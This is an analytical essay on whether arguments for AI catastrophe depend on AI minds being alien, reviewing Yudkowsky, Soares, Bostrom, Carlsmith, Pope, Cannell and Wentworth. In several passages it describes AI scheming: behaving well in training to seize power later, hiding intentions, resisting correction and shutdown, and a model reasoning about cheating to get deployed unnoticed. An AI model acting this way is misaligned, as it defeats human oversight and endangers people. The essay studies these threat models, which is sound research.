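# Does AI Risk Depend on AI Minds Being Alien?

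## The dispute and the terms it turns on

AI alignment is the study of how to get artificial intelligence to do what people want. Some researchers in the field believe that failure could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, once AI systems are far better than people at making and carrying out plans. They give two explanations for the danger, often together. One is that an advanced AI's mind will be alien, meaning that it will form in a way no human mind did and pursue things no person would think of pursuing. The other is that an advanced AI will work very effectively towards something other than what people want, which would be just as bad even if its mind closely resembled ours.

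It matters which explanation is right, because evidence that is relevant to one can have little relevance to the other. If researchers looked inside an AI system and found that it represents the world largely in human concepts, that should reassure people who fear AI because it is strange, but by itself it would give little reassurance to people who fear that AI will optimise the wrong thing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, expect AI motives to be very strange. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Quintin Pope, who argues from the practice of deep learning, disputes the view that AI minds are drawn from a vast range of mostly alien designs. Jacob Cannell holds that training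 on human writing partly copies human minds into the machine. John Wentworth is best known for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that very different minds learn many of the same concepts because the structure of the world favours them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, finds it plausible that AI motives will be strange but denies that catastrophe follows. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) argues that such systems can still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter. Steven Byrnes studies a hypothetical future AI that learns much as the brain does. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that such an AI would still need good social motives, which nobody yet knows how to write into code.

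### Knowledge, objectives and intelligence

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as an untrained neural network. Developers first pretrain it by running a huge amount of text through it, most of it written by people, and adjusting the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. They then train it by reward. The network produces answers, some procedure scores them, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes scores based on whether a solution to a maths problem is correct or on another AI model's assessment of a response. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the International AI Safety Report, developers increasingly seek improvements from training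 after pretraining. This later training need not make the systems stranger, but it means that we cannot infer their character from the human text alone.

Three terms help describe what this process produces. A system's world model is the part that predicts what is true and what would follow from an action. Its ontology is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. For example, a modern doctor's ontology contains viruses, while a medieval physician's contained the four humours. Its objective is what its choices tend to bring about or score highly, and an objective written as a number for each possible outcome is a utility function. A system can have an objective in this sense without having feelings. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of the book's supplement, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.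 Deep Blue behaved as though it wanted to win, but it had no passion for chess.

A good world model is compatible with almost any objective. A con man may understand his victim's wishes better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding for his own benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligent AI will know what people want, but they fear that it won't care.

The general form of this point is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, formulated it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, so the thesis leaves open whether some goals are irrational or immoral in a richer sense. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated motives, and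 an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, and a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is among them. Predicting that AI will have bad or bizarre goals requires a separate claim about how people will build it. Bostrom made such a claim before anybody had built large language models, when he said that simple goals such as calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build in than human values.

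His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, because those goals would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine built to compute digits of pi is not hostile to anyone, but it could compute more digits with more hardware and none if somebody switched it off. It would cooperate with people while that yielded the most digits, and stop as soon as it expected more digits from a world without them. Bostrom qualifies this thesis too. Seizing resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or that faces rivals of similar power.

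### The argument for catastrophe

The argument below combines the usual versions of the case for catastrophe, using the terms above. Each premise comes with a note on how it could depend on alienness.

1. Developers will build a superintelligence, a system far better than people at prediction, planning and invention. Alienness plays no part here, since a greatly enhanced copy of a human brain would qualify.

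2. Training will leave the system with an objective that differs from what people want. Alienness can come in as the explanation: a process so unlike a human upbringing may produce motives unlike any human ones. Other explanations are available. Soares, speaking to the podcast Clearer Thinking, pointed to the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which led our ancestors to eat well and leads us to Oreos and Doritos now that we can make them. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a brain-like learner whose motives fit its reward signal too closely. If human approval is part of the reward, such a system has a reason to force people to approve.

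3. The world that best satisfies this objective contains almost nothing that people value. Alienness can come in as distance, because the more foreign the objective, the less it is likely to overlap with ours. Defenders of value fragility reply that great distance is unnecessary: on their view, strong optimisation of slightly wrong values already yields a world of almost no value.

4. Gaining power and resisting correction would serve the objective, and no other motive in the system holds it back. The first half is instrumental convergence, which applies to familiar and foreign objectives alike; in a talk of December 2025 Carlsmith observed that the classic arguments for it cover even an AI with perfect values. Alienness can come in through the second half. Most people have scruples and attachments that would stop them from seizing power even if it paid, and an alien mind may have none.

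5. People do not notice in time, or they notice and cannot stop it. Alienness can come in by making the system hard to read. Carlsmith concedes this much, since strange motives make it harder to foresee how a system will act in a new situation.

6. So the system takes control and brings about a world that people would regard as worthless.

Alienness can thus strengthen four of the five premises, but none of them, as stated, requires it. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion. He reconstructs Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with a first premise about "strange alien drives", then replaces those drives with motivations that "aren't exactly right", and the remaining steps still follow. He considers the alien version a special case of an older worry.

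The substitution makes premise 2 more plausible, because it is much easier to believe that an AI's objective will be slightly off than that it will be utterly foreign. But premise 3 becomes harder to defend, since it must now hold for objectives that are slightly off as well as for wildly different ones. An argument that drops alienness therefore has to rely more on value fragility.

### Four senses of "alien"

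"Alien" can describe a system's design and origin, its concepts, its motives or its outward behaviour. People easily shift between these meanings, even though a system can be alien in one respect and familiar in another.

A machine with an alien design can still behave in familiar ways. Deep Blue searched vast numbers of positions and evaluated each one crudely, which is nothing like what a grandmaster does. Yet when an early version sacrificed a pawn against Kasparov in 1996, he called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". A machine's motives can also be familiar when its design is not. Bostrom discusses a high-fidelity emulation of a particular person's brain, running on a computer, which might inherit that person's motives despite its unusual origin, though he warns that the copying could corrupt them.

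Image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories, use alien concepts. Carlsmith gives the example of a picture of a gorilla altered so that a classifier labels it a school bus, while people still see a gorilla. The classifier doesn't tell gorillas from buses quite the way we do. But Carlsmith points out that classifiers also work decently on pictures unlike those in their training, so alien concepts need not show in everyday performance.

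They might not be harmless in a more powerful system. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI built to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, with the ability to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. In his scenario, the AI covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would distinguish those from real faces better than any person can. He may well be right, but that leaves open whether the system's objective would make use of the distinction.

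An AI could have alien motives and still use ordinary concepts. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It needs the concepts of sand, island and number, all of which it could share with us, but its single-minded devotion to counting is foreign. Bostrom contrasts it with an extraterrestrial, which evolution would have shaped and which might therefore care about food, injury, offspring and perhaps even its reputation. This is why he says an AI can be far less human-like in its motives than a space alien. The example shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is for a system that developers train on human writing.

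Finally, behaviour can look alien even when the apparent motive is familiar. In research on scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model wrote out its reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, and the text repeatedly lapsed into phrases such as "they parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade". Its aim, as far as one can make it out, was to be deployed and not get caught, which people can easily understand. Carlsmith, who quotes the passage, thinks it is unclear what to conclude from it.

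Yudkowsky and Soares stress the opposite combination, arguing that a language model can write like a person without being like one inside. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. She does not get drunk in the process, and her predictions would suffer if she did. If so, human-sounding text is weak evidence that a model's motives are human. The same reasoning applies to garbled text as evidence of inhuman motives.

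Much of the disagreement is about which sense of "alien" should count. Yudkowsky and Soares think a language model's outward manner is a mask, and that the danger lies in whatever is behind it. Carlsmith thinks the inner machinery is the wrong level to compare, because human behaviour also emerges from a tangle of heuristics. He would compare how whole systems behave on inputs they will actually receive, and worry only about differences from human behaviour that could be catastrophic.

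### When a premise is load-bearing

A premise is load-bearing if, without it, the conclusion no longer follows or becomes much less probable. Replacing "alien" with "not exactly right" addresses the first condition. The second requires comparing the probability of catastrophe if the first superintelligent systems have alien minds with the probability if they have human-like ones. The more these probabilities differ, the more the premise matters.

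Two imaginary researchers agree that alien superintelligence would be very dangerous but disagree about how dangerous human-like superintelligence would be. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Catastrophe if minds are alien | Catastrophe if minds are human-like | Overall risk if alien minds are 70% likely | Overall risk if alien minds are 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 60% | 55% | 58.5% | 56% |
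| Researcher B | 60% | 10% | 45% | 20% |

The overall risk is an average of the two conditional figures, weighted by how likely each kind of mind is. For A, with alien minds at 70 per cent, it is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.585. If new evidence persuades both researchers that alien minds are only 20 per cent likely, A's estimate falls by 2.5 percentage points and B's by 25. In each case the fall equals the change in the probability of alien minds multiplied by the gap between the two conditional figures. Most of B's estimate therefore depends on alienness, and almost none of A's does. Someone who put both conditional figures at 2 per cent would also think that alienness makes no difference to the risk, so a small gap does not imply a high risk.

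A comparison of the risks from alien and human-like AIs has to hold power constant. Carlsmith asked his audience how they would feel about a human being as an arbitrarily powerful dictator of the universe, and his own answer was "Not great." Comparing an all-powerful alien AI with a powerless human-like assistant would confuse the effects of power with the effects of alienness.

Here, a human-like mind is one that shares humans' learning machinery and concepts, whether or not it shares their motives. If we counted a mind as human-like only when it had decent human motives, human-like minds would be much safer than alien ones almost by definition, and we would learn nothing about whether thinking like a human makes an AI safer. Someone might reasonably hold that the difference in risk is negligible when "human-like" refers to design but large when it refers to motives, which is a reason to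 test each sense separately.

*an anthropomorphic ai dilemma* describes a danger in either case. If human-level AI works internally as humans do, its abilities could grow very fast, because such minds are easy to scale up on computers. If it does not, people cannot use their familiarity with human minds to tell what it is thinking or trying to do, which makes it hard to align. If both claims are right and the two dangers are equally grave, alienness would make no difference to the probability of catastrophe, but it would greatly change what one should do about it. The urgent problem would be speed if the AI is humanlike, and understanding the system at all if it is alien.

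## The argument from the size of the space of possible minds

The best-known reason for expecting AI minds to be alien is that there are so many ways to make a mind. Human minds occupy a tiny part of mind space, the set of all possible designs for a mind. A developer whose design falls elsewhere in that space will get a mind unlike ours.

1. Human minds fill a tiny region of mind space.

2. An AI's design could come from almost anywhere in the space, with no strong pull towards the human region.

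3. Minds outside the human region almost never care about people.

4. So an AI will almost certainly not care about people.

Few people dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is about how developers build AI, and premise 3 is about what the rest of the space contains. Neither follows from the size of the space, and several writers cited for the argument did not assert them.

### Where the argument comes from

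Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, wrote "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. He wanted to map the space, not warn anyone about it. He proposed that researchers survey what different kinds of system can do, then explain those abilities by the underlying mechanisms. He expected to find many discontinuities, rather than a single division between minds and non-minds or a smooth scale. Decades later, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he was still urging his colleagues to study many kinds of minds, not just those of adult humans, along with the niches they occupy, meaning the sets of requirements that different minds meet. None of this implies anything about what a typical mind would want.

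The size of the space depends on what counts as a difference between minds. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats minds as software and proves that there are infinitely many. Copying a mind whose favourite number is N and changing the copy's favourite number to N + 1 produces a different mind, and this step can be repeated without end. The proof works if a single fact is enough to make two minds different, but these minds differ only in their favourite number, which doesn't matter to anyone else.

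An infinite space is also a problem for premise 2. The designs on an endless list can't all have the same chance of being picked. If each chance were above zero, the total would exceed 100 per cent, and if each were zero, the total would be zero. A random draw must therefore make some designs more probable than others, and the size of the list doesn't determine those probabilities.

Yudkowsky gave the idea its familiar form in 2008, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. His diagram shows all humans as a dot inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than us but are still people in some sense. A wider region holds whatever those minds might grow into, and the rest of the sphere holds all other possible minds. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than you and a petunia. You and the petunia at least share some molecular machinery, such as the enzyme ATP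 synthase, which has barely changed in two billion years.

To avoid dealing with infinitely many minds, Yudkowsky considered only those that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. That still leaves about two to the trillionth power of them, a number with some 300 billion digits. Each is a possible counterexample to any claim that all minds do something, and a possible example for any claim that at least one does. Yudkowsky concluded that we should resist generalising over the whole space. He thought people go wrong when they imagine themselves in the place of an arbitrary mind and ask what they would do.

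This is a reasonable warning, and it applies to pessimists too. "No mind outside the dot cares about people" is also a generalisation over the whole space, with the same number of chances to be false. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky doesn't discuss how often such minds occur or which of them anyone is likely to build. One early reader asked why he should believe that this space exists at all, and another complained that Yudkowsky had not defined a mind. A third agreed that the space is very large but rejected the argument from ATP synthase, because things can share a building block without being similar. He observed that every English document contains the word "the", but that this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a foreign play.

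Bostrom used the same picture four years later. He remarked that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, yet their brains would look nearly identical side by side, and they are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. In this passage, headed "Avoiding anthropomorphism", he warned readers against assuming that an AI will have human passions. He concluded only that we cannot take it for granted that a superintelligence will share the values we associate with human wisdom. He thought we could still predict a system's goals from what competent designers intended, or from a human brain if the system is a copy of one, and some of its intermediate aims from instrumental convergence. He also remarked that simple goals would be easier to build than human ones, but this is a claim about engineering and does not depend on the size of the space.

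The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further in its answers to common questions. It called human minds a tiny dot in a vast space, and added that very different minds are unlikely to share the complex motivations of humans and other mammals. That last claim is close to premise 3. It rests on a causal explanation in which our emotions and attachments came from particular pressures on our ancestors, and a mind without that history has no reason to have them. This explanation may be right, but it would be just as strong if the space of possible minds were small. It also leaves open whether a system could acquire such motives another way, such as by learning from people who have them.

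### What a large space leaves out

Suppose there are a million possible designs and ten of them are human-like. If training is equally likely to produce any design, the chance of a human-like one is ten in a million, or 0.001 per cent. Now suppose training favours the human-like designs, making each one *w* times as likely as each of the others. The chance becomes 10*w* divided by (10*w* + 999,990).

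| How much likelier training makes each human-like design | Chance of a human-like result |
|---|---|
| No likelier than any other | 0.001% |
| 1,000 times | 1% |
| 100,000 times | 50% |
| 1,000,000 times | 91% |

The space is the same size in every row, so someone who knows only that ten designs in a million are human-like cannot tell whether a human-like result is nearly impossible or nearly certain.

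Learning from data can quickly produce a factor of 100,000. A training method might weight each design by the probability that the design gives to a text. A design that gives each word a probability 1 per cent higher than its rival does would then be 100,000 times as likely as the rival after about 1,160 words. Real training resembles this only loosely, but it uses trillions of words.

However, the extra weight goes to designs that predict text well, and these need not be human-like. Suppose that training eliminates all but a thousand designs, each an excellent predictor, and that the ten human-like designs are among them. If the thousand are equally likely, the chance of a human-like mind is still only 1 per cent. The objection therefore doesn't establish that AI will resemble us, and to judge whether it will, we have to find out which designs training favours, and why.

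Goertzel, who was once head of research at the organisation that became MIRI, makes the objection in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He grants that a mind picked at random from mind space would probably not care about humans, but points out that picking one at random would be bizarre and difficult. He says people will instead create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and an initial purpose of serving at least some people. His objection doesn't depend on language models, which he doubts will lead to human-level AI.

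Goertzel is right about the lottery, but when he says that the mind children will start with human values, he assumes that developers can put those values in, which is the question at issue. Developers aim at a small target, and if they miss it slightly, they will get a design close to it. The risk from a slight miss therefore depends on what share of the designs near the target are dangerous, however safe or dangerous the rest of mind space is.

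### Random plans and counting arguments

A later version of the argument is about plans rather than minds. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger asks readers to imagine a plan sampled at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that could be written in a formal language. We know nothing else about the plan except that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as building fast emulations of human brains. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that achieve something so hard work by gathering resources and removing obstacles, and people are both a resource and an obstacle.

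This argument is better than the one about minds because it specifies a weighting, which at least gives a definite distribution to draw from, and because the danger comes from what a difficult task requires, whether or not the planner has strange feelings or concepts. It applies instrumental convergence to plans. It still needs a reason to expect a trained AI's plans to resemble this random sample.

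Pope objected that one can describe any method of producing plans, including human learning, as random sampling with some weighting. The weighting determines which plans are likely, and he saw no reason to think that neural network training weights plans as Bensinger's example does. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* made a related correction to the idea that training picks at random from all the network settings that score well. He thought it would be more accurate to say that it picks from the *simple* settings that score well, because the training method is biased toward them. A bias toward simple networks also differs from a bias toward short plans, since a simple network might produce long and considerate plans.

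Defenders of Bensinger replied that they need not describe the AI's weighting of plans exactly, because an arbitrary weighting that differs from ours is unlikely to favour the sort of plans we favour. Pope answered that people's learning biases differ too, without making them mortal enemies. He gave the example of split-brain patients, who have ordinary values despite a very unusual brain architecture, since surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, then offered a more careful version of the argument. He suggested that human plans have special properties that come from our biology and culture, and that large neural networks will lack these properties, so their plans will differ from ours by much more than one person's plans differ from another's. In his version, instrumental convergence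 makes this difference dangerous.

I find Kokotajlo's wording the most defensible form of the argument, but

 it no longer relies on the size of any space. It relies on networks lacking the features that make human plans tolerable, and that is a claim about training.

Nora Belrose and Pope argued the general point in "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024). They mainly criticized an argument about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. According to that argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer because many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while few are the ones its developers want.

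Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. In a task with yes-or-no answers and twenty new cases, there are 1,048,576 ways to answer the new cases while agreeing with every training example, and only one gets them all right. If counting these ways predicted how a network would behave, a network that fit its training examples would do no better than chance on new cases. Networks often do very well on new cases, because training is much more likely to produce some solutions than others.

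One response is to count the settings of a network's internal numbers instead. Many different settings produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviour tends to have more of them. Someone counting settings can therefore predict that networks will learn. Someone who believes in scheming can fairly ask whether more settings produce schemers than honest models, but nobody has done that count.

A second response is that success on new cases is evidence about cases that resemble the training examples. A schemer and an honest model would behave alike in those cases, and would differ when a real opportunity to seize power arose. This makes the success of deep learning less reassuring, but the original counting argument still fails, because ignorance about rare situations is no reason to treat all possible goals as equally likely. In his 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith had already put more weight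 on a looser argument that many kinds of goals could lead to scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think that training avoids them all. That argument gives much better support for concern than for any particular probability of scheming.

### Pope's case for a narrow range of designs

Pope argued in 2023 that the designs developers might realistically use for powerful AI in the near future cover a surprisingly small range. He thinks Yudkowsky's sphere is misleading because real data with many dimensions almost never fill the space available to them. For example, nearly every possible arrangement of coloured pixels looks like static, and only a tiny fraction look like a photograph of a scene. Pope expects powerful minds to cluster in a similarly small part of the space of possible minds.

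Pope gives two reasons. First, few learning methods work well. Researchers have tried many alternatives, such as networks that rewrite themselves, and most have done worse than the standard recipe of learning to predict large amounts of data, followed by some training by reward. Pope believes the brain works on similar principles, although most of the engineers who arrived at the recipe were not trying to copy the brain. Second, few collections of data are suitable, and they consist mostly of human text. He thinks data shape a mind more than the details of the learning method do, so he expects AI minds to be closer to human ones than the methods alone would suggest.

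Pope also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. This suggests that training moves through far fewer dimensions than a network has. But the researchers found the 40 directions those numbers control by first recording ordinary training, so the result doesn't show that the directions could have been picked in advance. The experiment also covers only one network and one task. And a small number of dimensions can still contain very different minds, since even a single dimension can range from kindness to cruelty.

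His second reason has weakened since he wrote, because developers have come to rely more on training by reward. Rewarding a system for solving a maths problem reinforces whatever method works, whether or not a person would think of it. Text written by AI systems can also end up in the training data of later ones. These changes loosen the link with human writing, though they don't make the range of designs wide again. Pope himself thought the evidence on whether brains and artificial networks learn alike gave a small or moderate advantage to those who think they do, with murky implications for alignment.

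### Does learning from human text copy human minds?

Cannell makes the stronger claim that the width of mind space is "completely irrelevant", because nobody is choosing from it at random. He starts from distillation, a standard technique in which engineers train one neural network on the inputs and outputs of another until the new network imitates the old one. The engineers don't need access to the old network's internal workings. Cannell argues that human brains are also neural networks and that they produce everything people write, word by word, so training a language model on the internet partially distills human minds.

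He cites as evidence the models of early 2023, which could write poems and code but struggled to multiply large numbers, and responded to flattery. He says his view predicted such human-like quirks well in advance. He does not claim that this resemblance makes AI safe. Humans do not reliably wish one another well, so a copy of human thinking could be dangerous in the same ways.

The comparison with distillation is useful but inexact. An engineer who distils a network can usually feed it any input and record the probability it gives to each possible answer. Text records the one word that a writer chose, and little of what the writer was seeing, feeling or trying to achieve. It also mixes writing by a vast number of people. Cannell thinks that enough data will fill most of these gaps, much as one can reconstruct a picture from a fraction of its pixels. That is plausible for what people know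 and how they argue, but less clear for motives that they seldom write down or that they misdescribe.

Critics also reply that a system can reproduce human mistakes without thinking as humans do. Human thoughts cause human text, and modelling the thoughts is one way to predict the text, but there may be others. It can be hard to tell which way a system is using. In one small experiment, a programmer had an older OpenAI model predict the output of a short session in the programming language Python. The session set *a* to 3 and *b* to 5 and then swapped them. The model correctly gave 15 for *a* times *b*, but gave 1.0 for *a* divided by *b*, where the right answer is about 1.67. The programmer thought this looked like an inattentive person's mistake. A sceptic answered that a person who had forgotten the swap would have said 0.6. Both readings are reasonable, and we can't tell from a single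 error which is right, which is a reason to be wary of long lists of human-seeming quirks.

Some quirks of language models don't seem human at all. In early 2023 researchers found that certain odd strings, including a Reddit contributor's username, made OpenAI's models behave bizarrely. Asked to repeat one of these strings, a model might return an unrelated word, evade the request or insult the researchers. One critic of Cannell compared such a model to a realistic painted statue, which looks human, warts included, until somebody scratches the paint. The likely cause is that the strings had their own entries in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training text, so it had learned almost nothing about them. The episode shows that a model's resemblance to humans can end abruptly where it lacks human data, but it is only weak evidence about what models would pursue where the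 data are plentiful.

A more theoretical objection is that learning from the same data does not guarantee the same internal workings. A Solomonoff inductor is an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It could learn from the same data as people, with the same aim of predicting what comes next, and still be nothing like a person inside. Cannell answered that such a predictor would contain simulations of actual human brains. His critic agreed, but replied that having humans somewhere in a model doesn't mean that those humans choose what the system does. The critic's reply seems stronger. But real networks have limited computing power, which may push them towards the same shortcuts as brains. Researchers would have to measure the concepts inside these networks to find out whether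 it does.

Kokotajlo used a thought experiment to test the claim that language models are human. Suppose an alien species were capable of building an industrial civilisation, and we raised a group of its children in an orphanage on Earth where they had to watch television, read the internet and play video games. Everything Cannell says about similar learning and similar data would apply to these children at least as well as it does to language models. Kokotajlo expects that the children would still be less alien than a language model. Cannell thinks that if their brains were roughly the size of ours and had evolved in a parallel way, they would grow up as "mostly earthlings in alien bodies". He declined to say firmly whether they or the language models would be stranger.

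Their disagreement is partly about which sense of "alien" to use. The children would have had bodies, hunger and a childhood, and evolution would have given them drives of some kind, as it did us. A language model has none of that history but was trained on far more human writing than any child could read. It could easily have more human concepts than the children but stranger motives. The distillation argument is therefore strongest for concepts, but the case for catastrophe depends least on concepts being alien.

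### What the size of the space can still show

The argument from mind space works well against optimists who believe that any sufficiently intelligent mind will be decent. Goertzel comes close to this view when he says that, in practice, greater intelligence tends to bring wider compassion, with mammals warmer than reptiles and humans more broadly compassionate than most other mammals. But all of these animals evolved on one planet, and the warmest of them raise their young. Their minds are close together in mind space, so a pattern among them may not extend to a machine with a different history.

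If someone expected AI to be kind only because clever people are often kind, then learning that AI designs need not resemble people should return them to whatever the other evidence supports, not make them nearly certain that AI will be murderous. That conclusion requires premises 2 and 3, and the size of the space doesn't establish either.

Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on those who say that things will probably be fine. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to build something that might kill everyone, just as we expect engineers to show that a bridge will stand before we drive over it. But a bridge isn't likely to fall just because no one has shown that it will stand. The rule can justify caution even at quite a low probability of disaster, so it is not evidence that the probability is high.

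Defenders of the case for catastrophe can give up this argument and keep their conclusion. In a 2023 follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger wrote that people expect ruin because of many lines of evidence, not one crisp deduction. Cannell goes too far when he suggests that doom cannot be the default if Yudkowsky is wrong about mind space, because a slightly wrong reward could still give a human-like system a harmful objective. The two critics also see some danger themselves. In 2023 Pope put the probability of doom at around 5 per cent, and Cannell put it at perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. Cannell expects that if AI does end humanity, it will probably do so by gradually outcompeting us in the economy, which minds much like ours could also do.

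## Whether AI systems share human concepts

Most arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe don't require its concepts to be alien, but Wentworth thinks the risk depends heavily on whether they are. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he identifies the smallest change to his beliefs that would make him as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. He would have to expect AI systems to think in concepts fundamentally foreign to ours, in which case he considers a 99 per cent probability of doom reasonable. He gives that possibility a weight of about 10 to 20 per cent, so it contributes roughly that many percentage points to his estimate of the risk.

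He leans the other way because he finds the natural abstraction hypothesis more likely. Air is a simple example of how the world could lead very different minds to the same concept. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, too many for any mind to track. But most of the air's effect on anything outside it depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, because the remaining detail averages out. So a brain or neural network with limited memory has good reason to represent temperature if it has to predict engines or weather. Wentworth expects something similar to hold for most human concepts.

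### If nobody can translate

Wentworth assumes that developers will build agents that pursue goals with superhuman skill, and that these agents will be so powerful that people will have no bargaining position unless the agents already care about human interests. In a deliberately extreme version of the argument, he then supposes that human concepts can't be faithfully translated into the agents' ontology, for instance because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system.

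If an AI system does not share human concepts, several plans for making it safe fail. Developers cannot give it human values, because it has no way to represent them. It cannot reliably follow instructions either, because people express them in human concepts. If its goal is to keep humans around, it will keep whatever fits its own counterpart of "human", and it may replace us with something that fits equally well and takes fewer resources to maintain. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a network, would find only rough correlations that break down in new situations. Corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, might still be achievable if the idea is so simple that even a very foreign mind has it. Wentworth describes this as one of Yudkowsky's hopes.

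He doesn't expect matters to improve with time, because more powerful systems would have still stranger concepts. A clever system would also realise that its goals and ours must eventually diverge, and so have a reason to hide its intentions until it no longer needs us. Catastrophe follows once a system optimises hard enough for the flaws in the translation to matter.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the translation is fairly short and all of these plans become possible again. Someone would still have to make one of them work, and Wentworth himself doubts that ordinary training can reliably get an AI to pursue what its builders intend.

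He admits that the extreme version is oversimplified. If the hypothesis fails, he expects that a translation will exist but be very long, so developers would need great precision to get it into the system. Telling someone who knows about animals to look after the dog takes one sentence, but for someone who knows only the positions of atoms, the instructions would take volumes, and a mistake on any page might make them cover something that isn't a dog.

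The extreme version also conflicts with its own first assumption. David Jilk, a commenter, pointed out that a mind with no access to human concepts could not read our physics books and would have to rediscover electrons by experiment. Experiments take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. Such a mind would also be bad at manipulating people, and might not know that they were a threat. Jilk thought that a system that understood enough of our concepts to use our science would probably understand our values too.

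Wentworth imagines an AI that escapes this dilemma by modelling the whole world directly as quantum fields, the basic ingredients of modern physics. It predicts people by simulating them particle by particle. It can hold a conversation by calculating which sounds from its speaker would achieve its goal, and pass an exam by predicting what the examiner will mark as correct. It doesn't need the concept of a company, a promise or a person to do any of this.

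Another commenter did not see why this mattered. They argued that if someone asked the AI to improve a company in a way people would accept after long deliberation, it could predict what people would count as the company and what they would accept. Wentworth answered that the AI would still hold its goal in its own terms, which might match ours only in familiar cases. A third participant added that problems would start when there was no actual person to predict. "What a human would accept" would then refer to something inside the system that had matched human judgments during training but might not match them elsewhere. Ebenezer Dukakis replied that this is the usual problem of whether learning carries over to new cases, and that an AI that had learned to predict philosophers' books would have had a lot of practice extracting a philosopher's opinions from its simulation.

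The quantum example proves that a system could be capable, and good at predicting us, without thinking in our terms. But no real computer could run such a system, and the reason to expect shared concepts is that real minds cannot track every particle. Wentworth himself said he was playing devil's advocate. The example is much better as a warning that competent behaviour can conceal an alien way of thinking than as a forecast.

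### Electrons, effort and values

Yudkowsky replied in the comments a day later and partly accepted natural abstraction. He expects some overlap between human and AI concepts that predict the natural world, and it would not surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts of action. For example, a chair is something to sit on only for a creature that sits, and an AI may have very different ways of sensing and acting. He expects the least overlap in what he calls reflective concepts.

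A concept is reflective if its boundary depends partly on the mind that uses it. "Easy to understand" is reflective because it depends on who is trying to understand, whereas whether something is a gluon, one of the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, depends only on the thing itself. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" because it has nothing like effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He added that the concept may be general enough for an AI to have some counterpart. He thinks people tend to miss the dependence on the mind because they treat the boundary as part of the world, as if easiness were a property of the explanation. He considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

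Participants in the thread also listed "appealing" as reflective, and "apple" and "marriage" as not reflective. Martin Randall disagreed about "marriage". After a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that two people were never married, while Randall would say that they were. The answer depends on how one weighs law, religion and custom, so a concept can be more reflective than it looks.

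But one mind can often learn another's reflective concepts as facts about that other mind. Humans cannot see ultraviolet light, but biologists know which ultraviolet flower markings bees can see. Similarly, "easy for Alice to understand" is a fact about Alice, and a machine that never makes an effort could learn to predict it. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, applied this point to values. He argued that any system that has to predict people, or things people strongly influence, would benefit from representing what people want, because treating them as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. He also expected, less confidently, that such a system would represent what people would come to value if they thought longer. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps in predicting students' mistakes, and knowing what people are trying to express helps in the same way when they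 struggle to articulate their values.

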